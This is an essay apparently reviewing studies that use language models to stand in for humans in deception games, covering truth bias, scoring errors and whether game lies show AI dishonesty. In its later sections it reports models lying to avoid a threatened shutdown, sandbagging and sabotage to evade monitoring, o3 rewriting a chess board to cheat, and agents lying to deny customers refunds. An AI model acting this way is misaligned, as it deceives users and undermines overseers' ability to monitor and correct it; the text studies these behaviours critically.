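Research cited in *Distrusting minds, skeptical judgments?* found that more trusting people had a stronger truth bias but were no better or worse at telling lies from truths. A realistic group of simulated receivers should therefore vary in how much they believe, but much less in how accurately they judge.

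### Early models believed almost everything

*Generative AI Are More Truth-Biased Than Humans* (Markowitz and Hancock, 2024) was the first direct comparison of people and language models on this task. The human judges were right 50% to 53% of the time and judged 59% to 64% of statements true. The models, which included GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, judged between 67% and 99% true, depending on the prompt. They caught about 1% of the lies when the prompt only asked whether the writer was lying, and about 45% when it gave the real proportion of lies.

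These models are now several generations old, and later ones don't all share their trust.

### The same model can be trusting or suspicious

Markowitz and Levine (2025), in *The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments*, ran 12 studies with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. According to a university press article, *Can AI tell when someone's lying?* (Higley, 2025), the model played more than 19,000 simulated participants, judging recordings of people who were either lying or telling the truth. The researchers varied what the speakers talked about and for how long, whether the model received video or only sound, how many speakers were lying, and which persona the model had.

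Gemini was most accurate, at 57.7%, when people described their feelings about friends. It classified 71.7% of those statements as true, a higher rate than is usual for people.

In interrogations about cheating, the model judged more than three-quarters of the speakers to be lying. In one of the studies, it recognised 85.8% of the lies but only 19.5% of the truths, so it judged about four in five honest speakers to be lying.

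A researcher who compared only overall accuracy would miss this and conclude that Gemini was a good stand-in for a human receiver. If half the speakers had been lying, Gemini would have been right about 53% of the time, almost the same as the 54% in Bond and DePaulo's data. But it would have believed only 17% of the speakers, while people believe about 57%.

Longer recordings didn't help. Markowitz and Levine included interviews that people judge correctly more than 70% of the time. Cohen reports in *Can AI detect when a person is lying* that Gemini was right about 42.7% of the time on interviews that averaged a little over two minutes. Its accuracy fell to 15.9% when the share of liars was realistically low, because it suspected nearly everyone of lying when few were.

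The personas included an FBI agent and an undergraduate. Cohen wrote in a news report that the personas changed how suspicious the model was, but the researchers wrote in a later summary that the personas made no meaningful difference to accuracy or bias. The setting mattered far more, perhaps because an interrogation about cheating already suggests that somebody cheated. So writing "you are a trusting student" in the receiver's prompt may have very little effect.

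### Reasoning doesn't settle it

Reasoning models work through a statement before judging it, which might make them less likely to believe it. *Reasoning Isn't Enough* (Barkett, Long and Thakur, 2025) tested this with 200 hotel reviews, half of them fake. Eight models judged each review under three prompts. The main comparison paired a reasoning model with an ordinary one from the same developer, and the table gives the average share of reviews each judged true.

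| Developer | Reasoning model | Ordinary model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | o3: 54.5% | GPT-4.1: 90.8% |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet: 44.8% | Claude 3.5 Haiku: 66.8% |
| DeepSeek | R1: 78.7% | V3: 55.3% |

The reasoning models averaged 59% and the ordinary ones 71%. Barkett and colleagues conclude that reasoning reduces truth bias but leaves it above the human level. The first conclusion is uncertain because DeepSeek's reasoning model showed much more truth bias than its ordinary one, and o4-mini, a reasoning model outside the three pairs, identified only 7% of the fake reviews under the neutral prompt. The second is uncertain because 59% is at the bottom of the range that Markowitz and Hancock measured in people.

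They also interpret recognising truths but missing lies as sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with their users. This seems doubtful, because the user in these tests expressed no opinion about the hotel reviews, and a model can believe a review without trying to please the user.

The wording of the question had a large effect on some models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged 66.5% of the reviews true when the prompt asked whether the writer was lying or telling the truth, but only 29% when the prompt first said that the text might be deceptive. Both prompts mention lying, so it isn't easy to predict which wording will produce a humanlike receiver.

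A model can also be too accurate to simulate a person's judgment. With the second prompt, o3 was right 74.5% of the time, well above what people usually manage. The reviews came from a public dataset that the models may have seen in training, though Barkett and colleagues think the effect was negligible. Accuracy also varies widely with the material. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Miah, Anika and colleagues, 2025) reports accuracy of nearly 80% on interviews from real trials, but only slightly above chance on hotel reviews and opinions about friends.

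In the most recent of these studies, the models came close to the human averages. Markowitz and Levine (2026), in *Theory-Guided Deception Detection*, had four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, make 39,200 judgments of 700 statements. The statements came from five datasets and included denials of cheating, court testimony and hotel reviews. In the half of the runs where the models had no further help, they were right 54.6% of the time and judged 59.7% of the statements true.

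Markowitz and Levine also tested whether theories of deception would help the model. They chose seven and, in the other half of the runs, had a program look up relevant passages from each theory's main publications before the model judged a statement. The passages barely changed the overall averages of 54.5% judged correctly and 57.0% judged true. But the share judged true varied widely by theory, from 32.2% with the verifiability approach, which holds that liars avoid details that someone could check, to 88.1% with truth-default theory, which holds that people normally believe what they hear.

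Researchers could therefore easily choose instructions that make a model believe 57% of statements and so match the human average. That model could still be far too suspicious in one setting and too trusting in another. The human-looking average in this study pools four models and five kinds of material, and both the model and the kind of material affected the results.

### Buyers who sound trusting

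In a negotiation, a receiver has to act on the other player's claims, and the receiver's words may not match its actions. In their haggling experiment, where sellers often misled buyers, Miceli-Barone and colleagues also rated the buyers' credulity from 0 to 4. A buyer scored 2 if it evaluated claims critically and 3 if it tended to trust them without pushing back.

When the seller knew both sides' price limits, the five models' buyers had average ratings between 2.25 and 2.58. When neither side knew the other's limit, the averages were between 1.44 and 1.88. The buyer knew only a range for the seller's limit in both versions, so it had no better reason to trust the seller when the seller knew both limits. The difference may come from what the sellers said, from information in the buyers' prompt about what the sellers knew, or from the language model that did the rating.

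Yet the buyers that sounded more credulous got better deals and captured most of the gains from trade, whereas game theory predicts that those gains will go to the better-informed side. Miceli-Barone and colleagues suggest that the sellers' claims weren't credible enough to move the price, while the buyers' low offers pulled it down. A buyer can reply politely to a misleading message and still offer very little, so a rating based on the conversation is a poor measure of how much a lie earns.

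By contrast, when researchers trained a small model to sell at a profit, the average price in one version rose above the most that the untrained buyer model was supposed to pay. The buyer had access to its limit and lost money anyway. Believing the seller's claims about its costs couldn't justify paying more than that limit, so this looks more like poor bargaining than trust. A study that used the buyer model to simulate human customers would greatly overestimate how much a pushy seller can earn from people.

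This experiment had no human buyers. Data on real buyers' choices exist for other games, such as the persuasion games in Shapira and colleagues' study, and are a better basis for a simulated buyer than a credulity score.

### What the receiver's trust is worth to a liar

Gneezy's game makes it easy to calculate how much a badly simulated receiver changes the sender's gain from lying. In the mildest version, a receiver who believes 60% of messages gives the sender an average of 5.60 for a lie and 5.40 for the truth. A receiver who believes 95% gives the sender 5.95 for a lie and 5.05 for the truth, so the gain from lying rises from 0.20 to 0.90.

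If senders know this rate and their lying costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, 20% of them lie to the first receiver and 90% lie to the second. The same senders, with the same dislike of lying, therefore look mostly honest in one simulation and almost completely dishonest in the other.

This calculation assumes that the receiver believes true and false messages equally often. If the receiver instead believes truths with probability *t* and lies with probability *f*, the sender earns 6 − *t* by telling the truth and 5 + *f* by lying, so lying earns *t* + *f* − 1 more. The table applies this formula to the rates at which people and models believed statements in the experiments above. Those experiments used reviews and interviews instead of Gneezy's ready-made messages, so the gains are only illustrative.

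| Receiver | Truths believed | Lies believed | Gain from lying |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in Bond and DePaulo's data | 61% | 53% | 0.14 |
| GPT-4.1, hotel reviews, average of three prompts | 98% | 84% | 0.82 |
| o3, hotel reviews, prompt says text may be deceptive | 74% | 25% | −0.01 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, cheating interrogations | 19.5% | 14% | −0.66 |

A selfish sender would lie to the people and to GPT-4.1, be almost indifferent with o3, and tell the truth to Gemini. In this game, the sender's best choice depends only on *t* + *f*, which is twice the truth bias when half the messages are true, and not on the receiver's accuracy by itself. Someone who flips a coin believes half of all truths and half of all lies, so lying to them gains the sender nothing. Lying to o3 also makes almost no difference, even though o3 is right three times out of four.

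The relevant measure depends on the game. When a seller can sell a bad product only by lying, it is the share of lies that buyers believe. Such a seller would succeed twice as often with the coin-flipper as with o3.

The choice of human benchmark also matters. People judge about 57% of statements true when an experimenter asks them whether each one is a lie, but about 80% of Gneezy's receivers followed the sender's message. A lie gains 0.14 at the first rate and 0.60 at the second. A model that reproduced the lie-detection experiments perfectly could therefore be much too suspicious to play Gneezy's receiver. Markowitz and Hancock found that GPT-4 didn't suspect deception unless they asked about it. So the prompt should give the receiver the original instructions and ask it to pick an option, without first asking whether the message is true.

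### Whether the sender notices

A badly simulated receiver always changes the payoff from lying, but it changes how often the sender lies only if the sender responds to the receiver's behavior. In a single round, the sender has to rely on what the prompt says about the receiver or on its own assumptions. Over several rounds, it can learn how much lying the receiver will accept.

*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) tested 18 models as customer-service agents whose employers preferred to deny customers something they were owed, such as a refund. A simulated customer started with low, medium or high trust, which determined how readily it checked the company's policy. The agents couldn't see this setting. They lied about 38% of the time at every trust level, but their lies succeeded about 18% of the time with the least trusting customers and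 about 58% with the most trusting.

The researchers warn that these customers' trust isn't an estimate of how much real people trust such agents, so the 58% doesn't predict how often people would believe the lies. The steady lying rate is more informative because it suggests that the agents didn't adjust to how gullible the customer was. Human senders might have adjusted, as Jin and colleagues' senders did when feedback made receivers warier of silence.

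A simulation in which the sender learns from the receiver's responses needs a receiver whose trust changes as a person's would. If the model playing the receiver still accepts every message after ten lies have been exposed, the sender will learn to lie far more than people would. For a single round, it is simpler to replace the receiver model with choices drawn at random from those human receivers made in the same game.

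## Measuring the match and ruling out artefacts

Even with a realistic receiver, a researcher has to decide what counts as a match between a model and people. The model might match people's average, spread, or response to incentives, or it might correctly predict what particular individuals do. It can meet any one of these standards and fail the others.

### Two models that each pass one test

Suppose people lie more as the gain from lying grows, and a researcher compares them with two models. All the figures are invented.

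| Lying rate | Small gain | Medium gain | Large gain | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 20% | 40% | 60% | 40% |
| Model A | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Model B | 50% | 70% | 90% | 70% |

Model A matches the human average exactly, but its lying rate stays the same whatever the size of the gain. Model B lies far more often than people do, but its rate rises by 20 percentage points at each step, as theirs does. Model A would therefore score better in a study that compared averages. If the study instead correlated the rates across the three conditions, B would have a perfect correlation of 1, and A's correlation couldn't be calculated because its rate never changes.

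B's error is easier to correct. To see this, we can use a measure that Liang describes, called completeness, which is the share of the avoidable prediction error that a model removes:

completeness = (baseline error − model's error) / (baseline error − lowest achievable error).

A forecast's error is the squared difference between the predicted probability of lying and what the person did, with a lie counted as 1 and the truth as 0. A baseline that forecasts a 40% chance of lying for everyone has an average error of 0.240. The best forecast based only on the size of the gain is 20%, 40% or 60%, depending on the gain, and its average error is 0.213. That error can't reach zero because, at each size of gain, some people lie and others tell the truth.

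Model A makes the same forecasts as the baseline, so its completeness is 0. Model B's error is 0.303, which gives a completeness of about −2.4, worse than the baseline. Subtracting 30 points from each of B's forecasts raises its completeness to 1, but shifting all of A's forecasts by a constant would not improve them. A researcher could make the correction to B with human data from one condition, but would need data from another to check that the error is constant.

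Lying rates alone don't show how much people differ from one another. Suppose 100 people each play ten rounds with the medium gain, and 40 always lie while 60 never do. Model A lies at random in 40% of rounds. The overall rates match, but the number of lies per player has a standard deviation of 4.9 among the people and only about 1.5 among runs of the model.

In this group, a person's choice in the first round perfectly predicts their choices in the other nine. A model that kept forecasting 40% for everyone after that round would still match the average but would fail to predict individuals. Shapira and colleagues compared base and aligned models by how well they predicted individuals.

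### Similar profits from different choices

A real experiment shows how an average can hide a difference in spread. In *Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy*, Feng, Choudhary and Shrestha (2025) had models play the seller in 60 rounds of an auction. The seller sets a reserve price, the lowest price they will accept. If the highest bid reaches it, the winner pays the second-highest bid or the reserve price, whichever is higher. Each model played 40 sellers, each with the demographic profile of a real person.

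| Seller | Average profit per round | Average reserve price | Standard deviation of reserve price |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 32.8 | 27.3 | 23.3 |
| GPT-4o | 33.0 | 16.1 | 11.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 34.5 | 23.4 | 8.4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 34.1 | 18.2 | 7.6 |

The profits are similar because they depend mainly on what the bidders will pay. But the reserve prices, which the sellers chose, varied two to three times as much among people as among models.

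Running more simulations doesn't necessarily fix this. When Feng and colleagues ran each set-up three times, the results correlated above 0.99. Changing the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's answers are, made little difference. Forty simulated sellers may therefore provide much less information than forty people. Showing the models part of a real person's history narrowed the gap in variability but didn't close it.

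### Asking for 11 to 20 shekels

*Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates* (Gao, Burtch and colleagues, 2024) tested models on the 11–20 money request game. Two players each ask for between 11 and 20 shekels and receive what they ask for. A player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other receives 20 more. This game also has no lying, but it makes it easy to compare whole distributions of requests.

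Someone who doesn't think about the other player asks for 20. Someone who expects the other player to ask for 20 asks for 19, and earns 39 if they are right. Someone who expects 19 asks for 18, and so on. No single request is an equilibrium, because the other player can always do better by undercutting it or, at the bottom, by going back to 20. In equilibrium, players choose at random, asking for 20, 19, 18, 17, 16 and 15 with probabilities of 5%, 10%, 15%, 20%, 25% and 25%. Each of these six requests then earns 20 on average. So a model that always gives the same answer doesn't match people or the theory.

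The 108 people in the original experiment typically requested 17. Gao and colleagues had eight models from 2023 and 2024 play 1,000 times each, and every model's distribution of requests differed significantly from the human one. The more advanced models mostly requested 19 or 20. GPT-3.5 was the exception, and its requests varied even more than people's.

Newer models may miss in the other direction, since the reasoning models that Kader and Lee tested often went deeper than people.

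Gao and colleagues also changed the rules in two ways that earlier researchers had tried on people.

| Change to the rules | People | GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus | GPT-3.5 | Claude 3 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking for 20 also earns the bonus if the other player asks for 11 | Chose 19 more often | No change | Moved towards 12 | Moved towards 19, but reasoned more deeply overall |
| Every request below 20 costs the same three shekels | Little change | No change | Large change | Large change |

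Like people, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus didn't respond to the second change, but they matched people only because they didn't respond to either change. A good test of incentives therefore needs one change that affects people and another that doesn't.

Changing the wording without changing the rules also affected the answers. GPT-4 reasoned less deeply in Chinese than in English. Telling GPT-3.5 that it was a rational player or a human player made its answers less varied and moved them to depths of reasoning that are rare among people. Adding the demographic details of 143 real participants didn't make the models' answers more varied or more human.

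When the prompt included three sample answers, the models mostly copied them, whether the samples were common human choices or rare ones. Gao and colleagues compare this to a demand effect, in which participants work out what the experimenter wants and supply it, though simple imitation would produce the same answers.

Only one approach, training GPT-4o on the 108 human choices and reasons reconstructed from the original paper, produced a distribution that couldn't be distinguished from the human one. The model had already seen the results it was supposed to predict, so the match is little evidence of how it would behave in another game.

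Some of the mismatch came from models misunderstanding the rules. In their explanations, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3 Sonnet sometimes wrongly said that the bonus went to whoever asked for one shekel more.

### Looking more human than people do

One way to score the match is to compare the model's answer with a randomly chosen person's and count whichever is more common among people as more human. A model that gives a typical answer can then look more human than the person. Mei and colleagues appear to have used a score of this kind to compare chatbots with players on MobLab.

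However, this score rewards a model for always giving the same answer. In the mildest version of Gneezy's game, 36% of people lied. A model that never lies gives the more common answer, so it beats a random person 36% of the time and ties the other 64%. If a tie counts as half, it scores 68%, while a perfect simulation, which lies 36% of the time, scores only 50%. In the version where 52% of people lied, a model that always lies scores 74%. The best-scoring model would therefore never lie in the first version and always lie in the second, although people were divided in both.

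A score well above 50% is thus evidence that the model differs from people. The same applies to the Turing test, in which a judge talks to a person and a machine and must say which is which. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) reports that participants did no better than chance with three suitably prompted systems, and in some cases did worse. A judge who reliably does worse than chance has noticed a difference but takes it as a sign that the machine is the person.

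Judging one answer at a time can also hide a lack of variety. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, 647 people tried to tell a model's decisions in economic games from human ones. They did better than chance only in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where they were right 56% of the time. The model always cooperated in that game, while some people defected. A single cooperative choice could easily have come from a person, so the model's uniformity shows only across many choices. Researchers should therefore compare the full distributions of human and model choices, and how each distribution changes with the incentives.

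### Is there a truth to lie about?

Deception experiments need to show that the model had a truth to contradict. This is hard to show when the model is supposed to think of a secret and remember it, just as it is when the model is supposed to roll a die in its head.

Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026) explain in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* why a model without some form of private memory can't both keep a secret hidden and be sure of answering consistently with it. In a standard chat, the model's private reasoning disappears after each turn, so its next answer depends only on the visible conversation. Suppose that conversation fits both "apple" and "pear", and the user asks whether the word is "apple". A player with a fixed secret should answer yes if it is "apple" and no if it is "pear". But the model sees the same text in both cases, so it has the same chance of answering yes.

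Baldelli and colleagues test for consistency by copying a conversation into several branches and asking about a different candidate word in each. A model that rejects every candidate may never have had a secret, even though it looks dishonest. For example, a model that answers yes a quarter of the time in each of four branches, regardless of the word, will deny all four candidates in 32% of games (0.75⁴). Baldelli and colleagues therefore treat such denials as inconsistent.

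Marioriyad, Rohban and colleagues (2026), in *Lying to Win*, use a similar branching method but have the model write down its secret. The model chooses an object from a list of three to five, such as fruits or planets, and answers questions about it. Every reply includes a field for the selected object. The researchers then copy the dialogue into several branches and ask about a different object in each. They count it as deception if the model answers no in every branch.

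| Condition | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Model loses if it says yes to its object | 0% | 1.3% | 0.3% |
| Model will be shut down if it loses | 0% | 26.7% | 42.0% |

Because none of the models denied every object under the plain rules, forgetting alone is unlikely to explain the high rates in the last row. But the measure uses only the yes-or-no answers, so it can't distinguish a model that keeps "apple" as its selected object and falsely denies it from one that switches to "pear" when asked about "apple". Switching breaks the rule against changing the choice, which is closer to breaking a promise than to making a false statement. The selected-object field in each branch could show which happened.

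The percentages are also less precise than they look. Each condition had 300 games, but they used reorderings of only ten lists, and the list of five planets accounted for 120 of the games. The average therefore depends heavily on how a model behaves with that list.

### Has the model read the experiment?

A model may match people because its training data included the results of the human experiments. Gao and colleagues asked each model 100 times to reproduce the instructions for two games. The models succeeded 75% to 100% of the time with the beauty contest and almost never with the 11–20 game. Earlier studies had found that models reason at least as deeply as people in the beauty contest. This suggests that memorisation helps in well-known games, but the two games differ in other ways too. Even if a model can't reproduce the instructions for Gneezy's game, it may have memorised that about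 a third of the senders lied.

To check whether a study was in a model's training data, a researcher can ask the model for the published results as well as the instructions, but a wrong answer doesn't prove that the study was absent. Changing the game is more informative. The researcher could replace the dollar amounts in Gneezy's game with unfamiliar ones, rewrite the story around it, and record the model's predictions before running the new version with people. If the predictions match people's choices at the original stakes but not at the new ones, the original match probably came from memorized results.

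This check needs repeating for every new model. Gao and colleagues warn that a later model might learn the 11–20 results from their paper.

### When the scoring is wrong

The adviser benchmark shows how a scoring program can reverse a result. Hasani Balyani and colleagues' statistical receiver originally took the first number in each message and used one formula to convert it into a guess about the state. This worked when the messages were bare numbers. But when they told the models how many intervals the equilibrium has, some messages became labels such as "Interval 7" and others became ranges such as 0.51 to 0.74. The receiver read these as 7 and 0.51 and treated both as values on the same scale.

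At a bias of 0.01, 80% of GPT-5.5's messages contained a correct equilibrium interval, but the program gave the model an information score of only 0.170 out of 1 and estimated that it used only two intervals. When the researchers used separate formulas for ranges, labels and plain numbers, the score rose to 0.540, close to the equilibrium's 0.529, and the estimated number of intervals rose to six, one fewer than the true number.

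A second mistake affected the count of intervals. The program picked the number that minimised the remaining error plus a penalty of about 5.3 per interval. With 200 states spread between 0 and 1, the error is only about 17 with one interval and roughly 17/*K*² with *K* equal intervals. For a sender who reveals everything, the totals for one, two and three intervals are about 22, 15 and 18, so the program would always choose two, however precise the messages were.

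The researchers had preregistered both methods, which prevented them from choosing a method after seeing the results but didn't make the methods correct. They noticed the misread messages by checking the text directly for stated intervals, without using a statistical model. They now also require the interval counter to pass tests on invented senders, including one that follows the equilibrium exactly and one whose messages are meaningless.

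Small scoring errors matter most when lies are rare. Suppose a model lies in 20 of 1,000 messages, and a scorer catches all 20 but also labels 5% of the truthful messages as lies. It will report 69 lies, so the measured rate is 6.9% instead of 2%. Reading a random sample of the truthful messages by hand would reveal the error, though not what a sender had left out.

### Stakes that exist only in the prompt

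Gneezy's students were paid real money, while a model's dollars exist only as text. Stakes described in text can still change a model's behavior, since one sentence about being shut down raised Qwen's rate of denials from almost nothing to 42%. The model may have been trying to avoid shutdown, following the kind of story in which a threatened machine lies, or taking the threat as a sign that winning was very important.

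A useful control would tell the model that it will be shut down if it *wins*. If denials fall, the model is responding to which outcome triggers the shutdown. If they rise as much as they did under the original threat, the dramatic wording is probably responsible. For a fairer comparison with people, researchers could also run the game with people playing for imaginary money, and check whether the model behaves more like them or like the people who were paid.

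The model may also recognise that it is in an experiment. People in a laboratory know this too, so recognition alone doesn't spoil the comparison, but it becomes a problem if the model then adjusts its answer to what the researcher seems to want. To check for this, researchers can present the same choice and payoffs as a standard economics experiment and as an ordinary work task, then ask separate copies of the model what each text is for. If the model lies less only when the text is identified as an experiment, its rate of lying in experiments is a poor guide to how often it lies elsewhere.

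### What a study should report

Teo (2026), in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, lists 15 studies that compare models with people in strategic games. The list draws heavily on abstracts, so it is a guide to what to read and not evidence about the results. Most of the abstracts don't state how large the differences were. A reader can judge a comparison much more easily if the study reports:

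- the exact model version, dates, settings and full prompts, including any prompts that the researchers tried and dropped
- who the human subjects were, what they earned, and whom they thought they were playing
- the full distribution of choices in every condition, with margins of error for people and models
- how both responded to a change in incentives, and to a change that people ignore
- for predictions of individuals, the error of a simple baseline and the lowest achievable error
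- whether the model understood the payoffs, and how often it gave false messages when lying gained nothing
- where the truth was recorded before the model sent its message
- what the model could recall about the original experiment, and whether the match held in a new version
- the raw messages, and how well the scoring worked on messages whose correct score was already known
- how much the results changed with wording, language, the description of the stakes, and signs that it was a test

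## Using games to judge whether an AI system is honest

Even a study that reports all of this shows only how often a model sent false messages in one game. Readers usually want to know something broader, such as whether they can rely on the model's advice. A control such as setting all the payoffs to zero can show that the false messages weren't just mistakes. It is harder to show that the rules of the game didn't excuse the messages, that they reflect more than the role in the prompt, and that the model would behave similarly outside the game.

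### When the rules allow bluffing

Poker players accept bluffing as part of the game, but players in games with messages don't always expect deception. In Gneezy's game, a lie misled a receiver who had little reason to expect it. In Matching Pennies, a player who knows the payoffs has good reason to distrust the message, so a false message is much closer to a bluff.

It would be inconsistent to dismiss a model's choices in Gneezy's game because the experimenter permits lying by supplying the false message. The human players could lie too, and 64% of senders told the truth at the lowest stakes. Some of them may have expected the receiver not to believe them, but economists still treat the others' honesty as evidence that people dislike lying.

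We learn less about a system's honesty from a lie when the game permits lying. Suppose, using invented figures, that we think there is a 20% chance that a system misleads its users. In a bluffing game, 90% of systems that mislead users would lie, but so would 70% of those that don't. Seeing the system lie then raises the probability only from 20% to 24%. If the test is instead a report to a user who relies on it, and 90% of misleading systems but only 5% of otherwise honest ones would lie, a lie raises the probability to 82%. Any game in which honest systems also bluff will have the first test's weakness. A refusal to bluff in that game is more informative than a lie, since it lowers the probability to 8%, provided the system understood that lying would help it win.

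### The actor's defence

Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, compare a language model to an actor. A good actor can play a gangster who betrays his friends, but we can't learn from the performance how the actor treats his own friends. They argue that a model can take on many roles and has no single identity behind them. On this view, a model told that it is "Player 2" and should earn points is playing a competitive character, and any lies belong to that character.

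However, a deployed model also plays a role, such as customer-service agent or purchasing assistant, and customers only deal with it in that role. If a model lies when told to negotiate for profit, a firm that uses it to negotiate for profit should expect lies, whether or not they reveal anything about an underlying character. The actor argument is a good reason not to infer a model's character from a game, but the model's conduct in the game still matters if it will have the same role in deployment.

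Companies rarely need a model to play games like Matching Pennies, so its behavior as a player may not predict its honesty in the roles they do give it. Researchers can test how much the role matters by keeping the payoffs fixed and describing the model first as a player, then as an adviser, then as a user's assistant.

### What a model can do and what it tends to do

Capability is what a model can do when it tries or is asked to, while propensity is what it tends to attempt, including when nobody asks. Summerfield and colleagues point out that a model can have either without the other. For example, a system might try to prevent its own shutdown without knowing the right commands, or know the commands and never use them.

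One successful lie proves that a model can lie. Its propensity to lie is a rate that depends on the situation, so a figure such as 30% means little without a description of the situation. Experiments in which a principal orders a model to cheat measure capability and obedience. The adviser game with a hint about the intervals also measures capability. Matching Pennies comes closer to measuring propensity because nobody asks the model to lie, although the prompt does give it a reason to.

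OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with that model, reports tests of both Astra's capability to deceive and its propensity to do so. In the capability tests, OpenAI pushed Astra to evade monitoring. Astra could deliberately underperform without detection and could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks unnoticed. To test propensity, OpenAI gave Astra coding tasks and checked whether its final messages misrepresented the work unprompted. A low rate of misrepresentation suggests that Astra is not inclined to deceive people, but it doesn't mean that Astra would be bad at it if it tried.

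### What critics of deception research want

Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute compare research on AI scheming with attempts to teach language to apes in the 1960s and 1970s. They use "scheming" to mean covertly and strategically pursuing misaligned goals. The ape researchers relied on striking anecdotes, such as the chimpanzee Washoe signing "water bird" when she saw a swan. Enthusiasm faded after Herb Terrace systematically recorded sessions with his own chimpanzee and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the signs.

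Summerfield and colleagues argue that research on AI deception relies on anecdotes, often lacks hypotheses and control conditions, has weak theoretical foundations, and attributes intentions to models without enough evidence. In the best-known anecdote, GPT-4 pretended to be visually impaired so that a worker hired through TaskRabbit would solve a CAPTCHA. They note that a researcher suggested using TaskRabbit and did the browsing, and that the prompts aren't public, so we can't tell how much the researcher encouraged the lie. Later papers still cite the incident as an example of deception.

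Their complaint about controls also applies to some games. In a study where models played chess against a powerful program, OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the board in 74% of games and DeepSeek R1 in 8%, which is fairly clear cheating. But the researchers also counted unexpected moves as possible attempts to confuse the opponent, and those may just be bad moves. In another study, a model gave wrong answers after the prompt told it to, as we would expect from any model that follows instructions.

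Well-designed economic games address most of these criticisms. Researchers can measure rates over many trials, check statements against a recorded truth, and change one incentive at a time. Game theory predicts when lying should benefit a player, and human subjects provide a more sensible comparison than perfect behaviour. Taylor and Bergen cite Summerfield and colleagues' criticisms when explaining why they chose this approach. Their turn-order test is the kind of control the critics ask for, and their definition of deception requires no claim about intent.

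The complaint about contrived scenarios can also apply to games. Summerfield and colleagues criticise an experiment in which a model blackmailed an employee, because the story put the model under strong pressure and blocked its other ways of reaching the goal. A two-message game also blocks alternatives, since the sender can't decline to comment, propose a fairer split or ask what the receiver already knows. The lying rate is therefore measured in a situation that the model might seldom meet in practice.

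A game's instructions can also conflict with a model's training. Summerfield and colleagues imagine a model that is told to recommend one dessert but also told that another is better. It may waver between the two, and nobody would find that alarming. A model trained to be honest and then told to maximise its points faces a similar conflict. If it lies, this may show that the instruction outweighed its training, but little about any goal of its own. That result is still useful if future users will give the model similar instructions.

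### Does reasoning make models more honest?

The experimental results seem to conflict on how reasoning affects honesty. Taylor and Bergen found that models with stronger reasoning tended to misreport their choices more often, but Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026) found in *Think Before You Lie* that models became more honest when they reasoned before answering.

Yuan and colleagues gave models everyday dilemmas with an honest option, a deceptive option and a penalty for honesty. In one, a manager praises the user for an analysis that a teammate produced. Giving the teammate credit means losing a raise, which ranges from $1,000 to $100,000. The researchers wrote some dilemmas and adapted others from an existing dataset. Six open models from the Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Olmo 3 families either answered at once or first wrote 1, 4, 16 or 64 sentences of reasoning. The researchers then compared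 the probabilities the models assigned to the two options. They also tested Gemini 3 Flash.

When the models answered immediately, they favoured the honest option about 80% of the time, and less often as honesty meant giving up more. Reasoning before answering made the honest option significantly more likely across the model families. Longer reasoning generally helped more, although its length made almost no difference for Gemini.

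#### The proposed explanation

Yuan and colleagues think deceptive answers are less stable than honest ones, so almost any disturbance, including reasoning, tends to push a model back towards honesty. When they reran the same dilemmas, deceptive answers changed to honest ones much more often than the reverse.

That asymmetry would appear even if deception were no less stable than honesty, because the rarer answer will always look less stable. If every dilemma is run twice independently and 80% of answers are honest overall, "deceptive, then honest" and "honest, then deceptive" must be equally common in the long run, because nothing distinguishes the first run from the second. If each makes up 8% of the pairs, deceptive answers flip 40% of the time (8 out of 20) and honest ones 10% (8 out of 80).

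Another of their tests avoids this problem. They took the model's internal states at the end of two runs that gave the same answer, moved gradually from one state to the other, and checked whether the answer stayed the same along the way. For Olmo 3 7B, it did on every path between honest runs but on only half of the paths between deceptive runs. For Gemma 3 12B, the figures were 100% and 84%. Qwen3 4B and Gemma 3 4B showed no difference without added random noise, and little with it. The explanation may therefore be right for some models, but the evidence is weaker than the rerun results suggest.

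The researchers also asked Gemini 3 Flash to predict Gemma 3 27B's final answer from its reasoning, with any statement of the decision removed. Gemini identified about 97% of the cases that ended in honesty and 53% of those that ended in deception. Yuan and colleagues call the second figure no better than chance, but flipping a coin would also have mislabelled about half the honest cases, and Gemini mislabelled only about 3%. Half the cases were deceptive, so Gemini was right about 95% of the time when it predicted deception. The reasoning contains clues, but someone who relied on it to catch deception would miss nearly half the deceptive cases.

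#### Can both results be right?

The choice of models is unlikely to explain the disagreement, because both studies included Gemma 3 and Qwen3. Both results could hold, since Taylor and Bergen compared different models with each other, while Yuan and colleagues compared each model with and without reasoning. If a weak model lied in 20% of runs without reasoning and 10% with it, and a strong model lied in 40% and 30%, reasoning would reduce lying in both, but the stronger reasoner would still lie more.

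The studies also measured different things. Taylor and Bergen's models sent a message that could win them points, while Yuan and colleagues' models recommended what somebody else should do. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that a recommendation doesn't show how a model would act under pressure. Some of their deceptive options also don't involve false statements. Accepting a manager's praise in silence is an omission, and exploiting a bug to win an online match is cheating.

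The task seems the most likely explanation. In Matching Pennies, a model has little to think about except how to win, and one that reasons well will notice that it can win by getting the other player to believe a lie. An everyday dilemma also involves trust, reputation and harm to other people. In one of the published examples, a babysitter has given a vegetarian couple's child a chicken sandwich, and the parents ask who ate it. Gemma recommended that the babysitter claim to have eaten it, mainly to protect the child, which is a motive for lying that doesn't exist in Matching Pennies.

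Whether the model was told to deceive also matters. Taylor and Bergen cite work by Hagendorff in which step-by-step reasoning increased deception in some models, but they list it among studies of models that deceive when instructed. Reasoning could make a model better at deceiving on request but less inclined to deceive unasked.

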